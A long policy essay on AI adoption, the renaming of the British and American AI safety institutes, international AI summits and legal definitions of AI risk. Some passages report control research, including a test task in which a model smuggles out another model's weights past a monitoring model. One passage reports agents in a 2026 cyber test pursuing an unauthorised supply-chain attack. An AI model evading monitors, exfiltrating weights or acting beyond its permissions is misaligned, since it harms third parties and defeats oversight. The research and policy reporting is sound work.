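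Denmark has no AI developer to rival OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but many of its firms use AI. In 2025, 42% of Danish businesses with at least ten employees did so, compared with 20% across the EU and 5.2% in Romania, according to Eurostat figures reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. In the United States, where all three developers are based, the figure was 37% even among firms with at least 250 employees, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

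The comparison with Denmark has the same problem as the one with Britain. Eurostat and the Census Bureau ask different questions, so Danish firms may not actually be ahead of American ones. But Denmark's large lead over most of the EU clearly doesn't come from building frontier models. America's dominance in building them has also brought it only a modest lead in use, at least over Britain, with 43% of American workers using AI compared with 36% of British workers.

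This is possible because firms can use AI that someone else has built, often for free. In British manufacturing, retail and hospitality, firms most commonly adopt AI through free software, according to the ONS. A new national supercomputer will not do much to help a shopkeeper who doesn't know what to use a chatbot for.

Innovation policy mostly pays for computing power, research and start-ups. Adoption policy pays for training, for officials who know how to buy AI, and for assurance (checking that a system works as its supplier claims). The obstacles British firms report mostly concern adoption. About 18% of firms with 100 to 249 employees told the ONS that a lack of expertise had prevented or delayed their use of AI, and between 7% and 14% of firms, depending on size, cited the cost. An earlier ONS analysis found that many firms had trouble identifying a use for AI. Only 11% of firms with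 ten or more employees had given AI training to more than half of their staff.

The two policies can also conflict. A hospital that wants the best available system may choose a foreign one, which helps adoption but hurts a domestic start-up hoping for its first large customer. If the government tells the hospital to buy from the start-up, the start-up benefits but the hospital may get a worse system. GDS faced a similar choice when it bought Anthropic's model for GOV.UK Chat.

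Success in AI innovation or adoption can still help the other. The ONS cites a government survey in which innovative British businesses were more likely to use AI. The survey doesn't show whether the innovation or the AI use came first, and good management may explain both, because well-managed firms are also more likely to adopt AI. Most firms that use AI do so to improve existing operations, and fewer use it to develop new products. In the Oslo Manual's terms, much of this would be process innovation, if the change is significant enough to count as innovation.

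### What the action plans pay for

Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 covers both building and using AI. It recommended increasing public computing capacity for research twentyfold by 2030 and running more trials of AI in public services. Kyle presented it to Parliament as a plan for an innovation cluster, while DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* described understanding adoption and its barriers as essential to the plan's objectives.

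The British follow-ups in 2026 have been about adoption. DSIT published AI Adoption Plans for particular sectors in June and July, shortly before Burnham abolished the department. Its successor, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, then published the second round of the research, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). The report used 3,503 telephone interviews with businesses between January and April to measure how many firms use AI.

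In the United States, Trump's January 2025 order gave officials 180 days to write a plan for achieving AI dominance. The AI Action Plan, published that July, has a chapter on accelerating innovation that covers both removing regulations and the adoption of AI by companies and agencies. It attributes slow adoption in sectors such as health care to complicated regulation, distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. By early autumn 2026, however, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses were using AI, three percentage points above the national figure, according to a chart by Kent Applied.

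The January order also told the White House budget office to revise Biden's instructions to agencies on using AI. According to the OECD, the replacement, an April 2025 memorandum called "Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust", requires each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and set a policy on generative AI. Larger agencies must also publish a strategy for removing barriers to responsible use, covering computing infrastructure, data and staff training. Most of these requirements concern adoption, although the title also mentions innovation. Agencies must also follow minimum risk-management practices for "high-impact" AI, although defence and intelligence bodies are exempt from some requirements.

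The EU's Apply AI strategy, from October 2025, is the most clearly about adoption. It encourages organisations to consider AI first when solving problems, and directs about €1 billion towards using AI in industry and public services. It also turns the EU's network of "digital innovation hubs" into places where firms can try out AI. The hubs' main job was already to help firms use digital technology, so here too "innovation" partly meant adoption.

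A government that measures success by the share of organisations using AI may reward uses that achieve nothing. An agency that drops a tool after finding it useless in tests has done its job, but its adoption rate goes down. Britain's AI Playbook, which GDS published in February 2025, therefore tells public servants to be open to the conclusion that AI "is not the best solution for your problem". The OECD quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding of a "surprising lack of evidence" on how well AI tools work.

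### Do safety and ethics rules slow innovation?

Trump's order states as fact that earlier policies held back American innovation, but doesn't measure how much. Of the surveys here, the ONS's is the most useful on what holds firms back. In the second half of June 2026, 38,637 British businesses answered it, a response rate of 26.7%. Of those with ten or more employees, 41% reported no barriers to adopting AI. Firms cited regulation less often than cost or a lack of expertise.

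Comparisons between countries and industries also suggest that regulation is not the main obstacle to adoption. Denmark and Romania are both subject to EU law, but Danish firms are eight times as likely to use AI as Romanian firms. National rules differ, and much of the EU's AI Act did not yet apply in 2025, but EU legislation cannot explain most of that gap. In the United States, finance is one of the most heavily regulated industries, yet 33.9% of its firms used AI in the period ending 3 May 2026, compared with around 14% in retail. Banks and insurers do have more office work that suits AI, and they might use it even more with fewer rules.

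All of this evidence is about adoption, but the claim is about innovation. A rule that has little effect on firms using a finished chatbot might still delay the company that builds it. It might also stop start-ups from forming, which a survey of existing companies would miss. A proper test would compare similar developers with and without a particular rule, before and after it took effect. The results would probably differ from rule to rule, because a duty to report test results burdens developers much less than a ban does.

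Even a clear fall in innovation would not show that a rule was a mistake. The Oslo Manual's definition of innovation includes products that injure people, and safety rules exist partly to keep such products off the market.

### Do people use AI only when they trust it?

Supporters of safety and ethics rules often reply that rules encourage adoption, because people won't use what they don't trust. Kyle told Parliament that none of the government's hopes for growth were possible "unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents", and described assurance as a way to adopt AI safely. The OECD likewise lists guardrails, such as transparency requirements and oversight, among the things that help governments adopt AI in a trustworthy way.

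Some business surveys support this view. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports that, of 1,320 micro and small British businesses, only 21% used AI regularly and 6% had made it part of daily work across the business. Trust was among the obstacles, along with cost and skills. Other results are easy to overinterpret. *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) reports that 52.7% of Canadian firms had no plans to use AI. These firms may distrust AI, but some, such as a roofing company, may simply see no use for it.

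The best evidence against the strong version of the claim is a June 2025 Census Bureau survey of American households, which USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) summarises. In the survey, 35.1% of adults said that someone in their household had used AI to find information, but only 14% trusted the information it gave. Because the first figure covers use by anyone in the household, some of the adults who didn't trust AI may have been reporting a relative's use. The survey is also more than a year old. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many people use AI without trusting it.

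People can use AI without trusting it, because they can check an answer or ignore it. The most common uses were searching for information and brainstorming, neither of which requires people to rely much on the answers. Only 4.5% of respondents had used AI instead of hiring a person. Trust may therefore affect how much people rely on AI more than whether they try it. This could explain the shallow use that the ONS found among British firms, but so could a lack of expertise. To distinguish between these explanations, a government could offer the same tool to two randomly chosen groups of firms, with independent assurance for only one group, and compare how much each group used it after a year.

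Public services differ because the people who use them often have no alternative. A benefits agency could have very high adoption figures, with AI in every part of its work, even if most claimants distrusted the technology.

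## Renamed institutes and summits: how a change of word changes the work

In February 2025 the British government removed "safety" from the name of its AI testing institute, and by June the American government had done the same. A new name changes the work only if someone rewrites the mandate and managers then hire different people, run different tests, work with other agencies or drop a subject. In both countries some of these changes came before the new name, and some that the new name suggested have not happened.

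### What Britain first asked for

When the UK Government launched the institute in November 2023, it named four areas for early tests:

- help that a model could give to people who intend harm, such as cybercriminals, weapon-makers and organisers of disinformation campaigns
- effects on society, including manipulation, loss of privacy, damage to democracy, biased outputs and "systemic discrimination"
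- safeguards, and how easily an attacker can get past them
- loss of control, for example through a model that deceives its operators or copies itself

The government also decided that the institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The institute depended on companies' pledges for access to their models.

In the institute's founding document, ministers put both safety and security in scope, but they defined AI security narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attackers who might damage them or steal from them. An AI system helping a terrorist make a nerve agent therefore came under safety. When ministers renamed the institute 15 months later, they used "security" mostly to mean this kind of misuse.

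The tests soon covered less than the launch paper had promised. In April 2024 the institute tested publicly available models for cyber abilities, chemical and biological knowledge, safeguards and autonomous behaviour, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. By November it had added effects on society. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote that they were worried about AI that might "persuade and manipulate populations". They did not mention bias or discrimination, so bias had already become less prominent in the institute's account of its work three months before a minister formally excluded it.

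### The new name and the minister's reasons

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He explained it ten days later in a written statement to Parliament and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee.

The two explanations differ slightly. In the statement, published by UK Parliament, he said that the institute's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias", and that the name reflected what staff had "always focussed on". In the letter, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". The statement describes the institute's work, while the letter is close to an instruction. Under either wording, a researcher could still report bias found while testing something else, but a manager planning the next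 year's work would know not to propose a project on bias.

Kyle's "always" is true of the published tests but not of the 2023 launch paper, which listed bias and discrimination among the first things to evaluate.

He also told Onwurah that the change matched "public expectations" of such a body, but did not say how he knew what those were. The government also had an economic reason. In its original announcement, which the defence and aerospace trade body ADS reprinted as *UK AI Security Institute established*, it said a revitalised institute would raise public confidence in AI and "drive its uptake".

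The new mandate came with a new team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also told the institute to test models from any country, whether or not their developers let people download them. He named the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research as partners.

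Loss of control stayed in the institute's mandate when "safety" was dropped from its name. To justify this, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

### What the critics said

The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had cut bias from the renamed institute's scope and might leave no one responsible for a range of harms it had promised to address. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, said the government was downgrading ethics, which would weaken Britain's voice abroad.

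The government answered that other parts of Kyle's department dealt with these subjects. The department had a Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported new ways of reducing bias, and a programme on AI assurance.

This answer is reasonable for most discrimination. A biased hiring tool usually does harm in a particular use, and an institute that tests a few frontier models would probably never have examined it. The answer is weaker for the frontier models themselves, because the institute can test some of them before release and neither of the programmes Kyle named offers that access. If a new model gives worse advice to people with certain names, researchers outside the company may be unable to test for this until the public is already using the model. The published tests suggest, though, that Britain had largely given up the chance to check unreleased models for such bias before it renamed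 the institute.

AI Now, an American research institute, by contrast, took the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that Britain was moving towards using frontier AI in defence, and argued that weaknesses in such systems could endanger national security. The partnership alone is weak evidence of such a move, because Kyle's letter describes the laboratory's role as helping to assess models' scientific abilities, and the 2023 launch paper had already said that the British institute would draw on defence expertise.

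### The British institute before and after

The table uses the institute's own publications, with staff numbers for 2025–26 from the annual report of DSIT, its parent department at the time.

| | As the Safety Institute | As the Security Institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official subjects | Misuse, effects on society (including bias), safeguards, loss of control | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, human influence |
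| Models tested | 16 in the first year | More than 30 in total by December 2025 |
| Technical staff | More than 30 researchers, May 2024 | More than 100, 2025–26 |
| Money | £100 million to start the taskforce that became the institute | £66 million a year |

None of these numbers shows a break in February 2025. The institute tested 16 models in its first year and at least 15 in the following 13 months, about the same pace. Its staff grew a great deal, but it had been growing quickly from the start. The two sums of money are hard to compare because the first was an initial investment. In 2023 the government had promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year until 2030, as long as the institute still needed it, so the £66 million may just fulfil that promise.

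The list of subjects did change in May 2025, when the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* made criminal misuse a subject of its own. The agenda describes how the institute tested for it. Staff and other officials wrote requests for help with crimes, some plainly harmful and others with a possible innocent explanation. One asked how to embezzle money from a company without its auditors noticing. The team reworded and repeated the requests to make a larger set and put them to several models. Another language model then sorted the replies into refusals, answers of little substance and substantial answers.

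A model that gave many substantial answers was too willing to help. The method could not show whether that help was useful to a criminal, so the institute planned to compare people who had an AI model with people who had only a search engine. The institute was still building its criminal misuse team in July, when UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that it was advertising for someone to lead the work.

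The same agenda gives at least as much space to a subject that most people would call safety. A team on autonomous systems was studying whether models could escape human control. It had written 50 tasks that measure the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out another model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) while doing a legitimate job, without a monitoring model detecting it. The team also borrowed safety engineering methods from nuclear power and aviation, including fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes.

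The AI Security Institute's list of its posts up to October 2026 suggests that this kind of work grew after the renaming. Judging by titles and summaries, at least 15 posts since February 2025 are about models that might deceive, sabotage, cheat or escape their test environments, or about how to control and align them. Apart from the many posts on hacking, only three are mainly about fraud or other crime. In February 2026 the institute also announced 60 grants for alignment research, from a fund that had reached £27 million with its partners' contributions.

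The institute's publications are an imperfect measure of its effort. It says it cannot publish all its methods and aims because the work is sensitive, and its work with the police is perhaps the most likely to stay secret. But the research on control and alignment clearly didn't shrink, although someone who knew only the new name would probably have expected it to.

The AI Security Institute also continued some of its work on society. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, has chapters on loss of control and on societal impacts. The institute has published research on whether chatbots misinform voters, on models that flatter their users and on AI's effect on productivity at work. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) mentions a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. Manipulation and damage to democracy, which were among the social harms on the 2023 list,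 therefore remain part of the institute's work. No title in the list of posts mentions bias or discrimination, before or after the renaming.

Beaumont, then the director, still thought the institute had moved to a "clearer, more focused remit" in 2025. He had previously been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. What the remit excluded was certainly clearer, but it is less obvious that six subjects, ranging from biology to AI's effects on the economy, are a narrower focus than the tests of 2024.

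### The American institute becomes CAISI

In the United States, the change of mandate is easier to see in writing. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

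The old institute could not regulate anyone, since companies worked with it voluntarily, so "regulations" is a strange complaint. "Censorship" is easier to understand, because developers may train their models to avoid outputs that a government body calls harmful, even when its advice is optional. People who disagree with the government's idea of harm have reason to object to that.

The new mandate kept much of the old work. CAISI remained part of NIST, the standards agency, and would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models. It would focus on "demonstrable risks", and Lutnick's department gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

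There is a good case for this restriction, because testers have limited time and a measurable risk gives a developer something definite to fix. Alignment researchers would answer that loss of control over a very capable system may become demonstrable only when it is too late to prevent. In practice, CAISI has not read the phrase as a ban. Its January 2026 request for information on AI agents also covered models that nobody had tampered with.

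Two duties departed from the institute's earlier work. The first was to assess foreign systems, including any hidden "backdoors" or "malign foreign influence" in the models of America's adversaries. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, covering their abilities, cost and security, and how often their answers repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. CAISI was therefore still examining political content, though in a rival's products, even after a renaming meant to help end censorship.

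The second was to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This could conflict with testing. If CAISI found a serious weakness in an American model, a European regulator could cite the finding as a reason for a stricter rule, and CAISI would then have to argue against a rule that its own evidence supported. It could avoid this by opposing only unnecessary rules, but the officials deciding which rules are unnecessary would belong to the department that promotes American industry.

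CAISI's published work with the British institute also changed. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. This matches the new interest in foreign systems. However, there are only a few joint publications, and both institutes also do tests they don't publish.

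### The name or the government

Britain is the better place to look for an effect of the name change, because the same government was in office before and after it. Labour won power in July 2024. That November, Ilott and Leung still ran a "Safety" Institute and reported that the government planned to set out its role in an Act of Parliament. By the following May, the clearest differences were the criminal misuse team and the formal exclusion of bias.

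Kyle announced both together with the new name, so they look like parts of one decision rather than results of the renaming. He could have set up the team under the old name, since the 2023 launch paper had already mentioned cybercrime. American politics may have influenced the decision. In Paris on 11 February, three days before Kyle spoke in Munich, Vice President JD Vance criticised the emphasis on AI safety. But Kyle did not give this as a reason, and ministers rarely prepare a reorganisation in three days, so any American influence probably began before Vance's speech.

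In the United States, the new administration began changing the AI Safety Institute's work before renaming it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025. In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement, which dropped mentions of AI safety and fairness and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". The institute got its new name in June. The administration would probably have kept changing the work even under the old name.

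The pattern reversed in Britain in 2026. When Andy Burnham became prime minister, he moved the institute to the Cabinet Office without renaming it, yet ministers began to talk about safety much more. This suggests that ministers' priorities matter more than the institute's name, though Burnham took office in the same summer as several serious incidents with AI agents, which might have had a similar effect on any prime minister.

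A name could still have effects that don't appear in publications. It might attract a different kind of recruit, or make an intelligence agency more willing to share secrets. To measure the effect on recruitment, the institute could compare the backgrounds of people who applied for similar jobs before and after February 2025, though it would have to allow for the growing demand for AI researchers elsewhere.

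### Public safety returns, October 2026

In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called the safety of the British public a "non-negotiable priority". He used an example from the Industrial Revolution to argue that a law protects people only if the state has experts who can make it work. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed inspectors to enforce them. There were four at first, for thousands of mills.

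Narayan's idea of safety was broad. He began with "new social harms", under which he included a ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent and a social media ban for under-16s, and he promised that working people would not bear the burden of technological change. This is closer to the government's broad 2023 definition of AI safety than to the institute's remit in 2025. However, the choice between "safety" and "security" should not be given too much weight, because the speech's title uses both words, and three weeks earlier Narayan (2026) had told a parliamentary committee by letter that the overriding priority was "the safety and security of the British people".

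The measures announced that day were mostly about security and loss of control. The Cabinet Office said pilot projects using frontier AI had already found and fixed more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems, and it planned to extend the pilots. Officials would also look at how to identify and report near misses. Carrillo (2026) reports in *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* that Narayan thought a breach of British cyber defences "likely, if not inevitable".

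The AI Security Institute gained a larger role in setting technical standards and published its first thoughts on good practice for frontier developers the same day. Three weeks earlier, the government had tied it more closely to Burnham's AI Taskforce by giving Jade Leung a post at both, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports.

Narayan told developers they should not release a system if they could not control its risks, but the government had no power to stop them.

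### Is the institute fit for purpose?

That lack of power was central to an argument about the institute in autumn 2026. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether it was still fit for purpose. Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they build more powerful agents, but thought it was on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

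Defenders of the British lab can cite its results. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the lab's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, and that other governments were copying the lab. The Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules with some similarities to the British approach.

The main worry is access to companies' models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal right to see these models, so it relies on the goodwill of a few companies. In September the White House asked the leading American developers to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The testers regained access after 17 days. A delay that short does no lasting harm, but it showed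 that a third party could interrupt the arrangement.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore want the institute to depend less on testing models before release. It could help British assurance firms grow by developing Inspect, its free testing software, into an industry standard and by helping to set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the remit of "a security research body" and that ministers would have to widen the mandate deliberately. They also warn against overstretching the technical staff. The wider role conflicts with that aim, because engineers who are setting requirements for contractors have less time to test models.

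Members of Parliament wanted legal powers instead. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called the institute's work invaluable, but stressed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee listed ten gaps in British arrangements. The first is that nobody has defined which harms are acceptable and how much risk is too much. Others include the lack of powers to see models, check developers' safety claims independently and halt a release.

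A law would solve only part of the problem. The committee recognises that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a large company might comply. But if the White House asked the same company to wait, it would have to defy one of the two governments, and most such companies have more to lose by defying the American one. Legal powers would probably be more useful for making developers report incidents and prove their claims than for securing access.

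The committee had also had trouble reaching the institute. In early September its chair complained that a request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, according to a letter from the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called. Burnham was reorganising the departments during that time, which may fully explain the delay. Even so, the institute has few formal duties to Parliament because no statute established it, so MPs have to rely on its goodwill, much as it relies on the goodwill of companies.

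In 2026, during one of the institute's routine cyber tests, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. In October the institute published an investigation of why Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). Critics can fairly ask whether a body that let this happen should be advising others on containment. But the institute disclosed the failure, tightened its test environment and examined the model's behaviour in public, which is roughly what Narayan was asking companies to do.

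The institute seems well suited to its 2023 mission, which was to "minimise surprise". Nobody designed it to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, so the growing demand for it to have that power is a criticism of ministers more than of the institute.

### Summits called Safety, Action and Impact

Governments have also renamed the international AI summits. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The officials doing the work seem to have seen the summits as one series. Ilott and Leung called the May 2024 summit, which South Korea co-hosted with Britain, the "second AI Safety Summit". They then called the coming Paris meeting the "Third AI Action Summit", though no earlier summit had "action" in its name.

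The hosts changed the agenda along with the name. At Bletchley the discussion was mostly about misuse and loss of control. In Seoul, according to Ilott and Leung, 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain abilities without suitable protections, including the ability to help with chemical and biological weapons and to evade human oversight. Sixteen companies also promised to identify and manage the risks of their models. The French organisers gave much more room to jobs, culture, investment and AI in the public interest. In New Delhi the organisers divided the preparations among seven working groups. One dealt with safe and trusted AI, while others covered subjects such as skills, science and access to computing power.

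Each host chose a name to suit its own aims, so the new names did not themselves push safety aside. India, for example, has very few frontier developers and has far more to gain from spreading AI through farming and health care than from setting limits for such companies. Some countries also had little reason to attend a meeting about the products of a few American companies. They came when the agenda was broader, but that left less time for specific commitments like those governments made in Seoul.

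About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the closing statement in Paris on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which called for AI that is ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy, among other things. Britain and the United States refused to sign and gave different reasons, though many people assumed that Britain was following America. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security.

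Vance's speech in Paris comes closest to an American explanation. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He also said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier.

Britain officially found the statement too weak on security, while the United States objected to the regulation that such statements might encourage. Either government may have had other motives. Britain was hoping for good relations with a new president and was unlikely to admit that this influenced its decision. But its stated reason is consistent with what Kyle did in Munich that same week.

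A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was also voluntary. The word "impact" can't be the only reason they did, since a government can refuse a text it dislikes under any title.

The scientific report that Yoshua Bengio leads for these governments has instead gained the word "safety" in its name. The UK Government called it the "State of the Science" report in 2023. The interim edition of May 2024 had "the Safety of Advanced AI" in its title, and since 2025 the report has been called the International AI Safety Report.

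### The network of institutes

In November 2024 the new testing bodies, ten by Ilott and Leung's count, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By December 2025 it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Beaumont explained the change as a sign of "shared commitment to rigorous, evidence-driven approaches". Another, simpler reason was that neither the British nor the American member was still called a safety institute.

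The new name describes the network's published work fairly well. In July 2025, under the old name, its members reported on a joint exercise in testing AI agents for fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information. Since then, the network has met to agree on good evaluation practice, most recently in Seoul in July 2026. This work is useful because testers in Tokyo and London can get different results from the same model if one of them gives it more computing time.

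The new name leaves out the purpose of the measurements. Ilott and Leung had wanted governments to build a baseline of evidence, then set "red lines" for abilities that no model should have without protections, and finally agree on how to respond when a model comes close to one. Measurement and evaluation cover the baseline and help to show how near a model is to a line. They don't determine where the line should be. Members can still discuss that, but a government that would rather not now has a good argument that the question is outside the network's subject.

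Not every government has dropped the word "safety". Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after Britain dropped the name, and in May 2026 the two institutes agreed to share research and work together on evaluation methods.

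## What laws and executive orders define, and what they leave open

Legislators seldom define "AI safety" or "AI ethics", and both terms are too vague to tell a company exactly what a law covers. Legislators usually define a trigger instead, which is a fact about an AI system that brings a legal duty into force. The trigger may be what the system is for, what it can do or what kind of harm it could cause.

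### Triggers in Europe, California and Britain

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains 68 definitions, but none of safety, ethics or fundamental rights. It does define a "safety component" as a part of a product or AI system that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Engineers use "safety" in a similar sense. An AI system that is a safety component in a lift, for example, counts as high-risk if EU law already requires an outside body to check the lift.

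Other systems count as high-risk because of how people use them. The Act lists uses in which a mistake could damage someone's rights, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and decisions about public benefits. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people. Software that decides whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit would normally be high-risk. A chatbot that only explains the rules, as GOV.UK Chat does, probably would not be, although a wrong answer could cost the claimant just as much money.

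For general-purpose models the trigger is "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations. The definition mentions harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so it combines much of what other governments divide between safety, ethics and security. The EU's code of practice for these models names four main systemic risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report* would put most of these under malicious use or malfunctions, and uses "systemic risks" only for the social effects of widespread deployment.

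In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the Act. For high-risk systems, the proposal mainly changed when the duties would start, and it kept the three triggers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable risk that one incident involving a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyber-attack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control. The largest developers must publish how they assess and limit this risk.

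SB 53 also requires reports of "critical safety incidents". One kind is the theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, which security specialists would consider part of their field. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. The law does not define "safety". Because the harm must come from a single incident, a system that wrongly refused benefits to 100,000 people, one at a time, would not count as a catastrophic risk. The law also does not cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if better methods have made them as capable as larger ones.

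Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers the power to make AI safety regulations, aimed particularly at AI-generated content that is already illegal. The relevant definitions are therefore in the criminal law. If ministers keep to that aim, the regulations will cover abusive images but not an agent that escapes from a test environment.

The table adds Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026.

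| Law or order | What sets it off | What follows | A problem it would probably miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A safety role in a regulated product, or a listed use that affects people's rights | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | Bad advice from a general information chatbot |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Abilities of the most capable general-purpose models | Tests, incident reports, cybersecurity measures | A biased program that does only one task (often high-risk instead) |
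| California's SB 53 | A frontier model that could contribute to mass casualties or very large losses | Published plans, incident reports | Discrimination, however widespread |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Illegal AI-generated content | Regulations, if ministers write them | Loss of control |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Cyber ability above a threshold | An invitation to show the model to the government | Help with biological weapons |

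### A security order without the word "safety"

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces Executive Order 14409 in full. The words "safety", "fairness" and "privacy" do not appear in the order. Trump begins by crediting American success to his refusal to burden companies with regulation, using innovation in the sense of removing obstacles. He then writes that advanced AI strengthens the country but raises new national security questions. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the heading "innovation and cybersecurity", and "cybersecurity" is a more accurate word than "security" for most of what follows.

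Much of the order is about defending ordinary computer systems. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening federal networks and to help others, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get defensive tools. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs.

The part that deals with new AI models works as follows:

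1. Officials develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government secrets, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold.
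4. If the model does, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

Developers choose whether to take part. Trump added that nothing in this section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

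*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, points out that the order does not define its central term. The order gave the NSA director and the other officials 60 days, until 1 August, to decide what the term covers. The tests behind the decision are classified. There are good reasons to keep them secret, because attackers could learn from published tests which skills worry the government most, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

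The order doesn't define AI either, though the first AI order of Trump's second term borrowed a definition from federal law. The omission probably matters little, because only very capable models can become covered frontier models, and under the section on crime, prosecutors are to enforce existing laws against hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud when someone uses AI to break into a computer.

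According to the Congressional Research Service, the order continues a shift from AI safety to AI security. Its briefing gives "encoding alignment with human values" as an example of safety, and protecting AI from outside threats such as cyber-attacks as an example of security. The second example doesn't fit the order very well, because the NSA's threshold is about what a model could do to other people's computers, not about attacks on the model. The order uses "security" in all of its main policy senses, including protecting American inventions from theft, stopping criminals who use AI, defending networks with AI and keeping America's "global AI dominance", but the government asks to see a model based only on its offensive ability.

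American security policy still covers safety. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. It requires the systems that agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Engineers would call the first two properties safety, and alignment researchers would call the last two safety as well.

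### What a test of cyber ability would miss

President Trump's order defines a covered frontier model by its cyber ability alone. A model that could expertly help a terrorist make chemical weapons but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, so the early-access arrangement would not apply to it. President Biden's order, since revoked, also treated help with weapons and evasion of human control as signs of a dangerous model. CAISI still works on chemical and biological risks under its own mandate.

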